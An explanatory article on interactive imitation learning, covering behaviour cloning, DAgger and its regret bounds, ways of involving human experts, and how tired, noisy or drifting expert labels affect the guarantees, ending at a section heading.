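# Interactive imitation learning when the human expert is tired, inconsistent and changing

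## How interactive imitation learning works and what it asks of the expert

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill by copying an expert, usually a person. It suits tasks that people can do but find hard to write down as rules, such as steering a car or folding a shirt. In interactive imitation learning, the expert stays involved while the program practises. The program acts, and the expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches.

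Driving is the classic example. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project, among the earliest successes. Its neural network mapped a camera image of 30 by 32 points to a driving action. The network had a single hidden layer of only five units, and it drove a vehicle across North America.

A state is the situation at one moment, and a policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. A label is the action the expert says is right in a state.

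### Why copying recorded runs goes wrong

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which only needs the expert to provide demonstrations. For example, a person drives while a computer records each camera image and the steering angle the person chose. A standard learning algorithm then fits a policy to these pairs.

The recording contains few of the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to. A careful driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the data hold thousands of images from there and almost none from the edge. If the policy turns a little late into a bend, the car is nearer the verge than the driver ever was. The image now differs from everything in the recording, and the next steering angle is not much better than a guess. A bad guess takes the car further out, to a state even less like the recorded ones. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Interactive Imitation Learning*, say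 that the learner has no training data of "recovery" behaviour.

A driving policy's actions determine its next input, so a low error rate on the expert's states guarantees little about its error rate on the states it reaches itself. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the run, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Ordinary supervised learning does not have this problem, because a mistake on one input, such as a photograph to be sorted, does not affect the next.

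More data of the same kind need not help. Ross and colleagues had a human expert steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so that a badly steered kart falls off. The policy was a simple linear rule that set the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and they contained little about how to get back from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the data never covered standing right in front of one. (The expert in that game was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, not a person.)

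### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues addressed this problem by collecting labels for the states the learner itself visits. The basic form of their procedure, DAgger (dataset aggregation), works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and a computer records each state with the expert's action.
2. A learning algorithm fits a first policy to these pairs.
3. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
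4. The expert gives the right action for every state the policy reached.
5. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the algorithm fits a new policy to the whole collection.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. If the kart drifts to the edge of the track in one round, the next policy trains on images from the edge, each paired with the steering angle that leads back to the middle. After the final round, the developer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test, which is not always the last one.

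In an optional variant of step 3, expert and learner share control. At each moment of round i, the car carries out the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's with probability 1 − β_i. The expert's label goes into the data either way. Usually β_1 is 1, so the expert drives the whole first round, and later values shrink towards zero, for example by half each round. Mixing is meant to keep bad early policies from wasting time in states that a better policy would never visit. In the Mario game, when β was halved each round, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. This was only slightly further than the 2,980 he averaged when the learner had sole control from the second round on. Shrinking β by only a tenth each round made learning clearly slower, and Ross and colleagues report that the version without mixing often works best.

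With one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

*DreamVLA* (2026) compared DAgger with extra expert runs while holding the amount of data fixed, which isolates the effect of where the data come from. It trained a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks, starting from 200 expert runs. On two tasks the first policy never succeeded. Another 600 expert runs left both at 0%, whereas three DAgger rounds of the same total size raised them to 54% and 18%. On the other two, where the first policy already succeeded more than half the time, DAgger beat the extra expert runs by only 6 and 12 percentage points. Interaction therefore seems to matter most when cloning fails outright, at least in this simulation.

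### Three ways of involving a person

Step 4 of the loop is hard on the expert. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three arrangements for this step, each with a different trade-off between coverage, safety and the expert's effort.

In the original arrangement, the expert labels every state the learner visited, often after the run is over. The work adds up quickly. Twenty rounds on the kart track took about 20,000 labels, and modern robots make far more than five decisions a second. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a two-armed robot that takes 50 commands a second and has up to 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt. Labelling every command in one such run would take up to 10,000 labels.

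In the second arrangement, called robot-gated, a monitoring program requests the expert's help only when a warning signal crosses a threshold. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) estimates task progress from the camera images and hands control to the expert when progress drops sharply or stalls. The expert no longer has to watch all the time, but a mistake that does not trigger the monitor goes uncorrected.

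In human-gated methods, the person watches the learner and decides when to take over. In the driving experiments in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the expert took control of a real car by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Only the stretches under human control supplied new labels. Taking over feels more natural than steering a car that ignores the wheel, and according to *TILDE* (2026), the human-gated approach is the representative form of DAgger when a person supervises a robot. But the expert must watch constantly and react fast. Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for settings where a person cannot spot danger in time, and Li and colleagues identify the burden of watching as the obstacle to supervising whole fleets of robots.

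A method can also combine these arrangements. Confidence-Based Autonomy, an older method that Kelly and colleagues discuss, let the expert step in at any time and let the learner request a demonstration when its confidence was low.

In all of these, the person supplies a correction, meaning an action the learner should have taken. A person can instead grade how well the learner did. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), another survey, notes that grading takes no skill at the task, but that corrections tell the learner more directly what to do.

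### Four assumptions about the expert

Kakade and Sun's "key assumption" for the setting is that the learner can query the expert at any time and in any state during training. Other requirements are implicit in the notation. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) gives a typical formulation, in which the teacher's feedback is h = H(s, a), a function of only the state s and the action a that the learner chose there. The feedback therefore does not depend on the time of day, how many questions the person has already answered, or what the person guesses the learner will do with the reply.

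Put in words, the standard picture assumes four things.

1. The expert is always available. A real person goes off shift or looks after several robots at once, and leaves some states without a label.
2. The expert is accurate, so that each label is the action the expert really means. People make random slips, such as hitting the wrong key. They also make systematic errors, which lean the same way each time, for instance when they must steer without feeling the car respond. And they get tired, so that their error rate climbs with the number of questions.
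3. The expert is unchanging, and the same state would get the same label in the first round and the last. People drift: they get better at the task, pick up new habits, or adapt to the machine in front of them.
4. The expert answers without regard to how the learner will use the answer. Someone who wants a robot to move slightly left may push it far to the left, in the expectation that it will learn only part of the correction.

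The second assumption is the broadest, and working systems rely on it even when their builders doubt it. Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, mark every action in a human correction as a good action in training. They call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. Later in the paper, they write that an intervention disrupts the run, that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections do not by themselves give optimal supervision, "in contrast to theory". They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leave matters such as speed to reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves from a score of its results. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) observes that methods that learn from people physically pushing a robot arm make much the same assumption,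 taking the corrected motion to be better than the original.

Violating one assumption can lead to violating another. Kelly and colleagues argue that switching control back and forth between person and machine feels to the person like a delay in the controls. This perceived delay makes the labels less accurate and, over time, leads people to change how they drive (drift). Both problems come from the training procedure rather than from carelessness by the expert.

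### Present uses, with human and machine experts

Human corrections are now a normal part of training vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Amin and colleagues' system combines human-gated corrections with demonstrations and the robot's unsupervised attempts. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. Because the system learns from all three kinds of data, these results do not show how much the corrections contributed. Li and colleagues tested their monitor on eight tasks. In the four real ones, such as moving a slice of bread from a toaster to a bowl, a human operator took over a robot arm. In the four simulated ones, the expert was another trained policy. Studies often use human experts for real tasks and trained policies for simulated ones. A trained policy with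 fixed settings does not get bored, so the simulated results do not show how well a method works with a bored expert.

The other large use is in language models. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text it has already written. A small student model trained only on a larger teacher's writing therefore has the same problem as the cloned driver. As the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it, the student gets no supervision on the states that its own accumulated errors lead to. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher give its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the motivation to DAgger, though the two differ in detail. For example, DAgger keeps all its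 old data, while strict on-policy training uses only text from the current student. The developers of Solar Open 2 used on-policy distillation to merge twelve specialist models into one, and those of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used it with more than ten teachers.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original loop in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They trained small models to repair software over many turns. At each turn, a weighted random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted, and the teacher provided a label either way. The teacher's share of the turns shrank as training went on, as β does in DAgger.

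A teacher model meets several of the four assumptions almost automatically. It can answer at any hour, its fixed weights do not drift, and it has no plans for the student. Its accuracy is less certain. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that a teacher able to solve a problem from the start may still guide poorly when it has to continue from a student's unfinished, mistaken reasoning. Availability is also limited, since a student can often practise where no teacher is available to correct it. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies, is designed for that situation. It collects all the teacher's runs in advance and does not query the teacher once the student begins to act.

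## What the no-regret theorem promises

Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost over the expert's grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the length of a run. The first part of the proof bounds the cost of any policy that rarely disagrees with the expert in the states the policy itself reaches. The second part shows that DAgger produces such a policy, as long as some policy fits all the labels DAgger collects. Nearly all the theorem's assumptions about the expert are in the first part, so a learner can meet every requirement of the second part and still perform the task badly.

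### The bound for behaviour cloning

Let T, the horizon, be the number of steps in one run. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the kart is off the track and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π, and π* is the expert's policy. The learner usually cannot observe these costs, so it trains on a surrogate loss, which measures the disagreement between its policy and the expert's labels. In the simplest version, the loss in a state is 1 if the policy's action differs from the label and 0 if it matches, so the average loss is an error rate.

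Suppose that a cloned policy has an error rate of ε in the states the expert visits. The bound, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The chance that the policy leaves the expert's path during the run is at most Tε. After that, it may incur the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

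Some problems do show this growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. If the program makes one mistake per 1,000 predictions when it is given the correct previous output, it makes about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 when it uses its own previous output instead. In a sequence of 200 it makes about 17.7, nearly four times as many.

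### The cost of one wrong action

The DAgger bound uses a different error rate, measured in the states that the learner itself reaches. It also depends on the recovery cost u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish the run. Then Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) ≤ u for every action a and every state s that the learner can reach.

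The proof compares a row of imaginary runs. The expert drives the whole of run 0. In run 1 the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest, in run 2 the learner takes the first two steps, and so on up to run T, which the learner drives alone. Runs t − 1 and t differ only in who acts at step t. Both reach that step under the learner's control, and the expert finishes both. If the learner picks the expert's action at step t, the expected costs are equal. If it picks another, run t costs at most u more. The expected difference is therefore at most u times the learner's error rate at step t. Adding up all T differences gives

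J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the learner's error rate on its own states.

In a run of 100 steps with a recovery cost of 2 and an error rate of 0.01, the learner makes one wrong action on average. Each wrong action adds at most 2, so the average extra cost is at most 2. The full theorem for DAgger adds a constant. With the same error rate on the expert's states, the bound for behaviour cloning is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is uninformative because no run of 100 steps can cost more than 100.

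The comparison slightly favors DAgger because the two error rates are measured on different states. A cloned policy only has to fit the expert's ordinary driving, which may be easier than fitting labels from the edge of the track. If cloning had an error rate of 0.0002 on the expert's states, its bound would also be 2. Newer analyses are also much more favorable to cloning when the learner's policy class contains the expert.

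The uTε bound is strong only when u is small, which is the case if the expert can recover within a few steps from wherever a mistake leads. The kart track is a mild case because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle. A real car on a cliff road isn't put back, so one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run. Then u is close to T, and uTε is no better than T²ε. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with three small artificial tasks. DAgger's extra cost is of order kTε when the expert needs k steps to recover, but every method can end up at T²ε when recovery is impossible.

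The recovery cost u depends on the expert as well as the task. After the learner's mistake, the expert has to act from a situation the expert might never have got into. A racing driver may recover from a skid that would end a novice's run, so the novice has a larger u on the same road. In plain DAgger the expert never takes over, so the collected labels don't measure u.

Steering needs a slightly different definition because no policy matches a joystick position exactly. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) defines the loss as the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, and defines recovery cost per unit of distance. A slightly wrong angle then adds only a little to the bound.

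### Training as a repeated game

The remaining problem is to find a policy with a low error rate on the states it visits. Ordinary training cannot optimize this directly, because every change to the policy also changes those states. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds of training as an online learning game.

In round i, the learner commits to a policy π_i and runs it, and the expert labels the states it visits. These labels define the loss for the round. For any policy π, ℓ_i(π) is the average disagreement between π and the expert in the states that π_i visited. The learner's loss is ℓ_i(π_i), which is the error rate of π_i on its own states. The learner can also use the labels to compute the loss of any other policy on those same states.

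Regret compares the learner's total with that of the best single policy in hindsight. Averaged over N rounds, it is

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − ε_N, where ε_N = min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π).

The hindsight error, ε_N, is the average loss of the single policy that best fits all the data collected over N rounds. A learning method is "no-regret" if its average regret, γ_N, goes to zero as N grows. For example, if four successive policies have error rates of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 on their own states, the learner's average loss is 0.12. Its average regret is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 if the best single policy would have disagreed with 2% of all the labels.

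The N policies, each measured on its own states, have an average error rate of ε_N + γ_N, so at least one of them has an error rate no higher than that. By the earlier bound, that policy's extra cost on the task is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N).

DAgger fits each new policy to all the data so far. Online-learning theory calls this strategy Follow-the-Leader. It is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that the loss, as a function of the policy's parameters, is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The regularised linear rule from the kart experiment meets this condition, and deep networks do not. Under it, γ_N shrinks about as fast as 1/N, so a number of rounds proportional to uT, up to a logarithmic factor, brings the regret term down to a constant:

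J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

This version assumes an unlimited number of runs in each round. In the example of 100 steps and a recovery cost of 2, uT is 200, so the guarantee requires hundreds of rounds. Training the kart took fifteen, with laps of about 1,000 steps. The theorem covers the worst case, and real tasks can be far easier.

Letting the expert share control during training adds another term to the bound, because the labels then come from states that the expert and learner reached together rather than states the learner reached alone. If the expert acts with probability β_i at each step, the two distributions of states can differ by up to 2Tβ_i, so the bound can only show that they are close once β_i falls below about 1/T. A Mario stage takes about 150 steps. If β halves every round, it falls below 1/150 in round 9. If it shrinks by a tenth each round, it is still 0.135 in round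 20, the last of the experiment, when the expert chooses about 20 of the 150 actions. This fits the slow learning that Ross and colleagues saw with that setting.

### How many labels a finite sample needs

With only m runs per round, the learner sees an estimate of its loss, and chance adds an error. Ross and colleagues bound it with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a running total of chance errors can stray even though each policy depends on earlier data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the best policy in the sequence rises by at most √(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)), if no single loss exceeds 1. To keep the effect on task cost constant, the number of rounds N must be of order u²T² log(1/δ). The bound becomes

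J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε̂_N + O(1),

where ε̂_N is the hindsight error on the runs actually collected. This is something a developer can compute from the training data.

In the running example, keeping the chance term to one unit of cost with 95% confidence takes about 240,000 runs, or 24 million labels. A person giving one label per second would need more than nine months of nonstop work. Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis could lower the required number of rounds to one roughly proportional to T.

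Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reach a far smaller figure under stricter conditions. The expert's policy must be one of the B policies the learner can choose from, and it must always give the same action in the same state. In their variant, the expert labels one randomly chosen moment of the learner's run each round, and the learner updates at once. After N labels, the extra cost is at most uT(log B + 2 log(1/δ))/N. With a million candidate policies and the same confidence, about 4,000 labels bring the extra cost in the example down to 1. Much of the gap comes from assuming that the learner can copy the expert perfectly, which makes the hindsight error zero.

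### Choosing which policy to keep

The theorem guarantees that the sequence contains a good policy, but it doesn't identify which one. DAgger returns the policy that performs best on validation, which requires more expert labels, because measuring a policy's error rate on its own states means running it and labelling the states it visits. Checking each of the twenty kart policies on 1,000 newly labelled states would take 20,000 more labels, as many as training used. If these labels share the faults of the training labels, the check will favour a policy that has learned those faults. Measuring task performance directly, for instance by counting falls from the track, avoids this problem when performance is easy to observe.

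Ross and colleagues note in a footnote that the same bound holds, on average, for a policy picked at random from the sequence, which requires no more labels. This is unattractive in practice, since a random pick from the kart policies would have a one-in-four chance of being one of the first five. The last policy is the natural choice, but the guarantee applies to it only if the distribution of visited states stabilizes over the rounds, which does not always happen.

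### Where the four assumptions enter

The table matches each assumption about the expert to the step of the proof that uses it.

| Assumption | Step that uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | Each round's loss averages over all the states the policy visited | The loss covers only the answered states, and the error rate in the others is unknown |
| Accurate | Matching the label means taking the expert's action, which adds no cost | Matching a wrong label can add up to u |
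| Unchanging | The same π* stands in every round's loss, in u and in J(π*) | One policy may be unable to fit the labels of all rounds |
| Indifferent to how the learner uses the answer | The label depends only on the state | The same state gets different labels as the learner changes, or an exaggerated one |

Small gaps matter because the bound multiplies them by uT. Suppose the expert in the running example answers in 90% of the states and the learner matches 99% of the answers. If the learner is wrong in all the unanswered states, its true error rate is 0.109, not 0.01, and the bound on the extra cost rises from 2 to almost 22.

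### Low regret with bad labels

The definition of regret uses none of the four assumptions. The losses can change in any way from round to round, even if an adversary chooses them to make the learner fail. Regret only compares the learner with other policies on the labels it received, so the no-regret property still holds when the expert is tired, impaired or malicious.

An inconsistent expert weakens the conclusion about the task. If the expert chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, every policy disagrees with half the labels on average, so no policy does better in hindsight than the learner did, and regret is close to zero. But ε_N is about 0.5, so in the running example uTε_N is 100, the same uninformative bound as before.

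An expert who changes their mind can have the same effect. If a driver wants the car to pass obstacles on the left for half of the rounds and on the right for the other half, a single policy must contradict half of those labels. There is also no longer a single π* whose cost can serve as the theorem's benchmark. Dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each round, is the usual tool for labels that drift.

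A consistent mistake is harder to notice. If the expert always steers too wide in left-hand bends, a policy can fit those labels perfectly, and ε_N may be zero. The theorem still holds, but π* is now the policy that the labels describe, so the learner ends up close to that policy's cost, however high it is. A developer can see a large ε̂_N in the training data and investigate, but a small ε̂_N shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable, not that they are right.

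A policy can have low loss and still perform badly, even when every label is perfect. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's label is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff at once can therefore agree with the expert almost all the time. The bound still holds because u is enormous, but a method that counts every disagreement equally penalizes driving off the edge no more than any other mistake.

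Their remedy, AggreVaTe, trains on costs instead of matching actions. The learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, then the expert drives for the rest of the run. The total cost from that moment on becomes the training example. The recovery cost drops out of the bound because the loss already includes the cost of each mistake. However, the method requires more of the expert, who must finish a whole run to produce one example and be able to rescue the car from wherever the learner left it.

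### When no policy in the class matches the expert

The hindsight error can also stay high when the expert is faultless but the learner cannot do what the expert does. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a human driver who understands hand gestures at a junction that the car's sensors may not pick up. Similarly, a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies. More data or computing power does not remove this kind of error. Researchers call the setting agnostic when they do not assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy.

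Li and Zhang's 2024 agnostic analysis writes the DAgger bound as the sum of two terms, uTε_N and uTγ_N. The regret term shrinks with more rounds. The other term, which they call the policy class bias, depends on which states the learner visits, so nobody knows its size before training. A developer could bound it in advance only by making a further assumption, for instance that one policy in the class rarely disagrees with the expert across a broad range of states.

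They also show that a learner can meet every condition of the theory and still settle on the worse of two policies. In their example, a person is learning to ski from an expert who takes a fast route and stays on it. Policy A takes an easy slope and incurs a total cost of 1 over a run of 100 steps. Policy B starts down the fast route, makes a wrong move at the second step and incurs the full cost from then on, 99 in total. Each policy makes one wrong move per run when it skis alone. But on the states visited by either policy, B disagrees with one fewer label than A, because B gets the start right and A would make the same wrong move as B on the fast route. Any no-regret learner that chooses between the two therefore ends up choosing B in nearly every round. The theorem allows this outcome because the recovery cost is 99 and B's error rate is 0.01, so uTε is exactly 99, which equals B's total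 cost.

AggreVaTe does not solve this problem. Ross and Bagnell describe a similar failure with two roads, one short and narrow between cliffs and the other long and safe. The expert takes the narrow road without trouble, so the expert's costs make it look attractive, even if no policy in the learner's class can stay on it.

Ross and colleagues also rely on a convex loss for the no-regret property, but the count of wrong actions is not convex. Developers commonly train on a convex substitute, but when no policy fits the labels, minimising the substitute can lead to very different policies from minimising the error count. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, studied learners that use the error count directly. They constructed tasks in which every policy in the class leads to states where that policy is wrong. In a version with 100 steps, whichever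 policy the learner picks has a loss of at least 0.99, while the best single policy in hindsight averages at most 0.5. The average regret therefore never falls below 0.49, even if the learner picks its policies at random.

Their solution is to mix policies within a run. At every step the learner draws a fresh policy from the class, according to a set of weights, and takes that policy's action, rather than keeping one policy for the whole run. This makes the loss linear in the weights, so standard methods bring the average regret to zero. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, getting the regret term below a target e takes u²T²/e² labels, compared with T⁴/e² for the matching term in behaviour cloning. In the running example with a target of 1, that is 40,000 labels compared with 100 million.

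Keeping a weight for every policy is impossible when the class is large. The 2022 paper avoids this by assuming there is a small set of states such that any two policies in the class differ on at least one of them. The 2024 paper instead assumes access to a sample of states broad enough to cover wherever any policy might go. The learner trains an ensemble of policies, each on the collected labels plus a few made-up examples from this sample, and acts using a mixture of them.

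Li and Zhang also tried a simpler version, Bootstrap-DAgger, which needs no such sample and trains each of five policies on a random resampling of the data. On four simulated walking tasks, it beat ordinary DAgger in every case but one, where they were about even. The gain came from the states the ensemble visited while collecting labels. A single policy trained on the ensemble's data did about as well as the ensemble, whereas averaging five policies trained on DAgger's data helped little. The expert in these tests was a trained network with random noise added to its actions, not a person.

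Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and others for the case where the expert is outside the policy class. In the worst case, any algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy must query the expert, or a simulator of the task, about as many times as there are policies in the class, which can be as many as 2 to the power T. This holds even when the expert reports the long-run cost or reward of each action. The bound does not conflict with the DAgger theorem, because uTε_N can be arbitrarily large.

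Better results are possible if the learner can represent the expert's value function, which is the long-run reward to expect after each action if the expert carries on from there. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, assume only this, so the learner need not be able to represent the expert's policy. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, with no difference in the result, is hard to copy action by action, but both choices have the same value.

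Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions along the learner's own runs, as DAgger does, without access to the rewards. It sets the policy one time step at a time, looking for choices that no candidate value function rates as clearly worse than the expert's. They prove that OVI can learn with a number of queries polynomial in the horizon, and that no method using only recorded runs can do the same in general under that assumption. In simulated control tasks, they shrank the learner's network while keeping the expert's 64 units wide. OVI outperformed DAgger and behaviour cloning, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller.

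## Random label errors and when they average out

Suppose the expert in the running example, which has 100 steps per run and a recovery cost of 2, chooses left or right at each step. The expert always knows the correct action but presses the wrong key at random one time in ten. A policy that always chooses the correct action disagrees with about 10% of the labels, so its measured loss is about 0.10. The bound uTε on its extra cost is then about 20, although its actual extra cost is zero.

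Errors like these raise the measured loss of every policy without changing which policy is best. Let η be the label noise, the probability that a label is not the action the expert intended. With two actions and the same η in every state, a policy with a true error rate of e has an expected measured loss of

η + (1 − 2η)e.

At 10% noise, a policy that is wrong in 1% of states has a loss of 0.108, and one that is wrong in 5% has a loss of 0.14. The better policy still has the lower loss, so a learner with enough labels finds it. But the noise shrinks the gap between the two from 0.04 to 0.032, and 40% noise would shrink it to 0.008, so the learner needs more labels to detect it.

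A developer who knows η can recover the true error rate by subtracting η from the measured loss and dividing by 1 − 2η. The result is sensitive to small mistakes in estimating η. If the measured loss is 0.108 and the developer assumes η is 0.09 when it is 0.10, the estimated error rate is 0.022 instead of 0.01, and the bound rises from 2 to 4.4.

Noise that varies from state to state is harder to handle, because a wrong action adds less to the measured loss where the labels are noisier. A policy that is right everywhere still has the lowest expected measured loss, as long as the expert is right more than half the time in each state. But if no policy in the class can be right everywhere, the learner will tend to give up accuracy in the noisy states, which may be the dangerous ones.

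### What averaging costs

The simplest remedy is to ask about the same state several times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value, gives the price. The majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−n(1 − 2η)²/2). To push that below δ, the learner therefore needs

n = 2 ln(1/δ)/(1 − 2η)²

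answers for each choice. The inequality is cautious, and an exact calculation gives lower numbers. For δ = 0.01 they compare as follows.

| Label noise η | Answers per choice, by the formula | Answers per choice, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 58 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 231 | about 130 |

A policy that is right everywhere then disagrees with at most 1% of the majority labels, which lowers the bound in the running example from 20 back to 2. At 10% noise, the number of labels for one run rises from 100 to 1,500 under the formula.

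The number of answers needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the probability that an answer is wrong and 1 − 2η is the probability of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. This difference is 0.8 at 10% noise and 0.2 at 40%, so 40% noise requires sixteen times as many answers as 10%.

Random errors can often average out even if the expert never labels the same state twice. A policy that treats similar states alike pools their labels, so twenty labelled images from the same bend work much like twenty labels for one image. A policy flexible enough to memorise every label does not pool them and will copy the errors. With steering angles, random errors appear as scatter around the intended angle rather than as flipped labels. If these errors average zero and have a typical size of 5 degrees, the mean of 25 independent labels is typically off by 1 degree.

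### Margins and the RAVIOLI query rule

Real experts are more certain in some states than in others. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) models an expert who draws each label from a probability distribution that depends on the state. The ideal policy always takes the most likely label. The margin in a state is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely. If the expert answers "left" 70% of the time, "straight on" 20% and "right" 10%, the margin is 0.5. If two labels tie for most likely, the margin is zero, and the learner can't tell which is better, however many answers it collects. If the most likely label is itself a mistake, as with biased labels, averaging makes the learner more certain of the mistake.

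RAVIOLI, an algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues, estimates the expert's label probabilities and queries the expert only when the answer could change the learner's choice. At each step of a run, it does the following:

1. It takes the action that its current model rates likeliest.
2. It computes Δ, the largest difference in this state between the current model's probabilities and those of any other model in the class that roughly agrees with it on the states it has asked about.
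3. It asks the expert for a label if the current model's margin is no larger than 2Δ.
4. If it asked, it updates the model with the answer.

The factor of 2 applies when the models output probabilities directly; other kinds of model add a constant. Suppose the current model gives left 80% and right 20%, a margin of 0.6. If Δ is 0.2, no plausible model could reverse the order, so the learner goes left without asking. If Δ is 0.35, a plausible model might reverse it, so the learner asks. Noisy answers alone do not keep the learner asking. If the expert chooses left 60% of the time and right 40%, the learner can stop asking once Δ falls below about 0.1, even though the expert's next answer would still be nearly a coin toss.

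Sekhari and colleagues bound both the reward the learner loses and the number of questions it asks. Take N runs of T steps, with B candidate models for each step. For a threshold g, let L be the number of moments in all N runs at which the ideal policy would have been in a state with a margin of g or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total reward lost over all the runs is at most

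T·L + T² log B/g²,

and the number of questions is at most

T·L + E·T² log B/g².

Both hold for whichever g gives the smallest value. E is the eluder dimension of the class, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which the answer at each state is not settled by the answers at the earlier ones. It is about d for models that are linear in d features, but it is very large for some classes. In one example from the paper, each rival model differs from the truth in a single state, so the learner must ask about nearly every state to rule out all the rivals.

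If the ideal policy never reaches a state where the margin is g or less, L is zero and the total loss stops growing with the number of runs. The average loss per run then goes to zero, however noisy the individual labels are. The DAgger bound stays at 20 even for a policy that makes no mistakes, because it uses the raw disagreement with the labels. The 1/g² in both formulas reflects the number of labels needed to average out the noise, as in the repeated-label calculation.

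### Why the margin matters only on the ideal path

If Sekhari and colleagues had reused the DAgger proof, L would have counted low margins in the states that the learner visits. The learner can end up in any state, so the guarantee would have required an expert who is confident everywhere. They consider this unrealistic to expect of a human driver, who may be sure of the right action in ordinary traffic but unsure in a rare emergency.

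Their proof avoids the problem by following the learner and the ideal policy from the same starting state. They visit the same states until they choose different actions, so the first difference always occurs in a state that the ideal policy also visits. If the margin there is small, L already includes that state. If the margin is large, the learner has misjudged a clear case, and the query rule limits how often that can happen. The proof then counts the rest of the run as lost, so it doesn't matter how confused the expert would be in later states.

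Unlike the DAgger bound, Sekhari and colleagues' bound has no recovery cost u. It treats every mistake as if it ruined the rest of the run, which makes the bound looser, but it requires nothing of the expert in the states after a mistake. These conditions are more believable than DAgger's for a person who drives well but has never been in a skid.

They tested the idea on Cartpole, a standard control problem in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. The expert was a trained controller that reached the maximum score of 500. It gave its real action while the cart was within 2 units of the centre, where the ideal policy always stays, and answered at random anywhere else. RAVIOLI needed more rounds than DAgger to learn the task but far fewer questions. For the same number of questions, it even outperformed a learner that asked at every step and always received the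 ideal action.

In other tests, two, three or five experts were each reliable in only one band of cart positions and answered at random elsewhere. No expert could balance the pole alone, but a learner could by following whichever expert its models rated most confident. It also made better use of its questions than a learner that asked every expert at every step.

These results support the claim about the ideal path, since the expert was useless away from it. They provide little evidence about slips on the path, because the expert made none in the single-expert test. The learner was also a network with only four hidden units and used an approximation to Δ. Sekhari and colleagues note that the exact calculation is practical only for simple classes, such as linear models.

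### Recorded runs from an expert who slips

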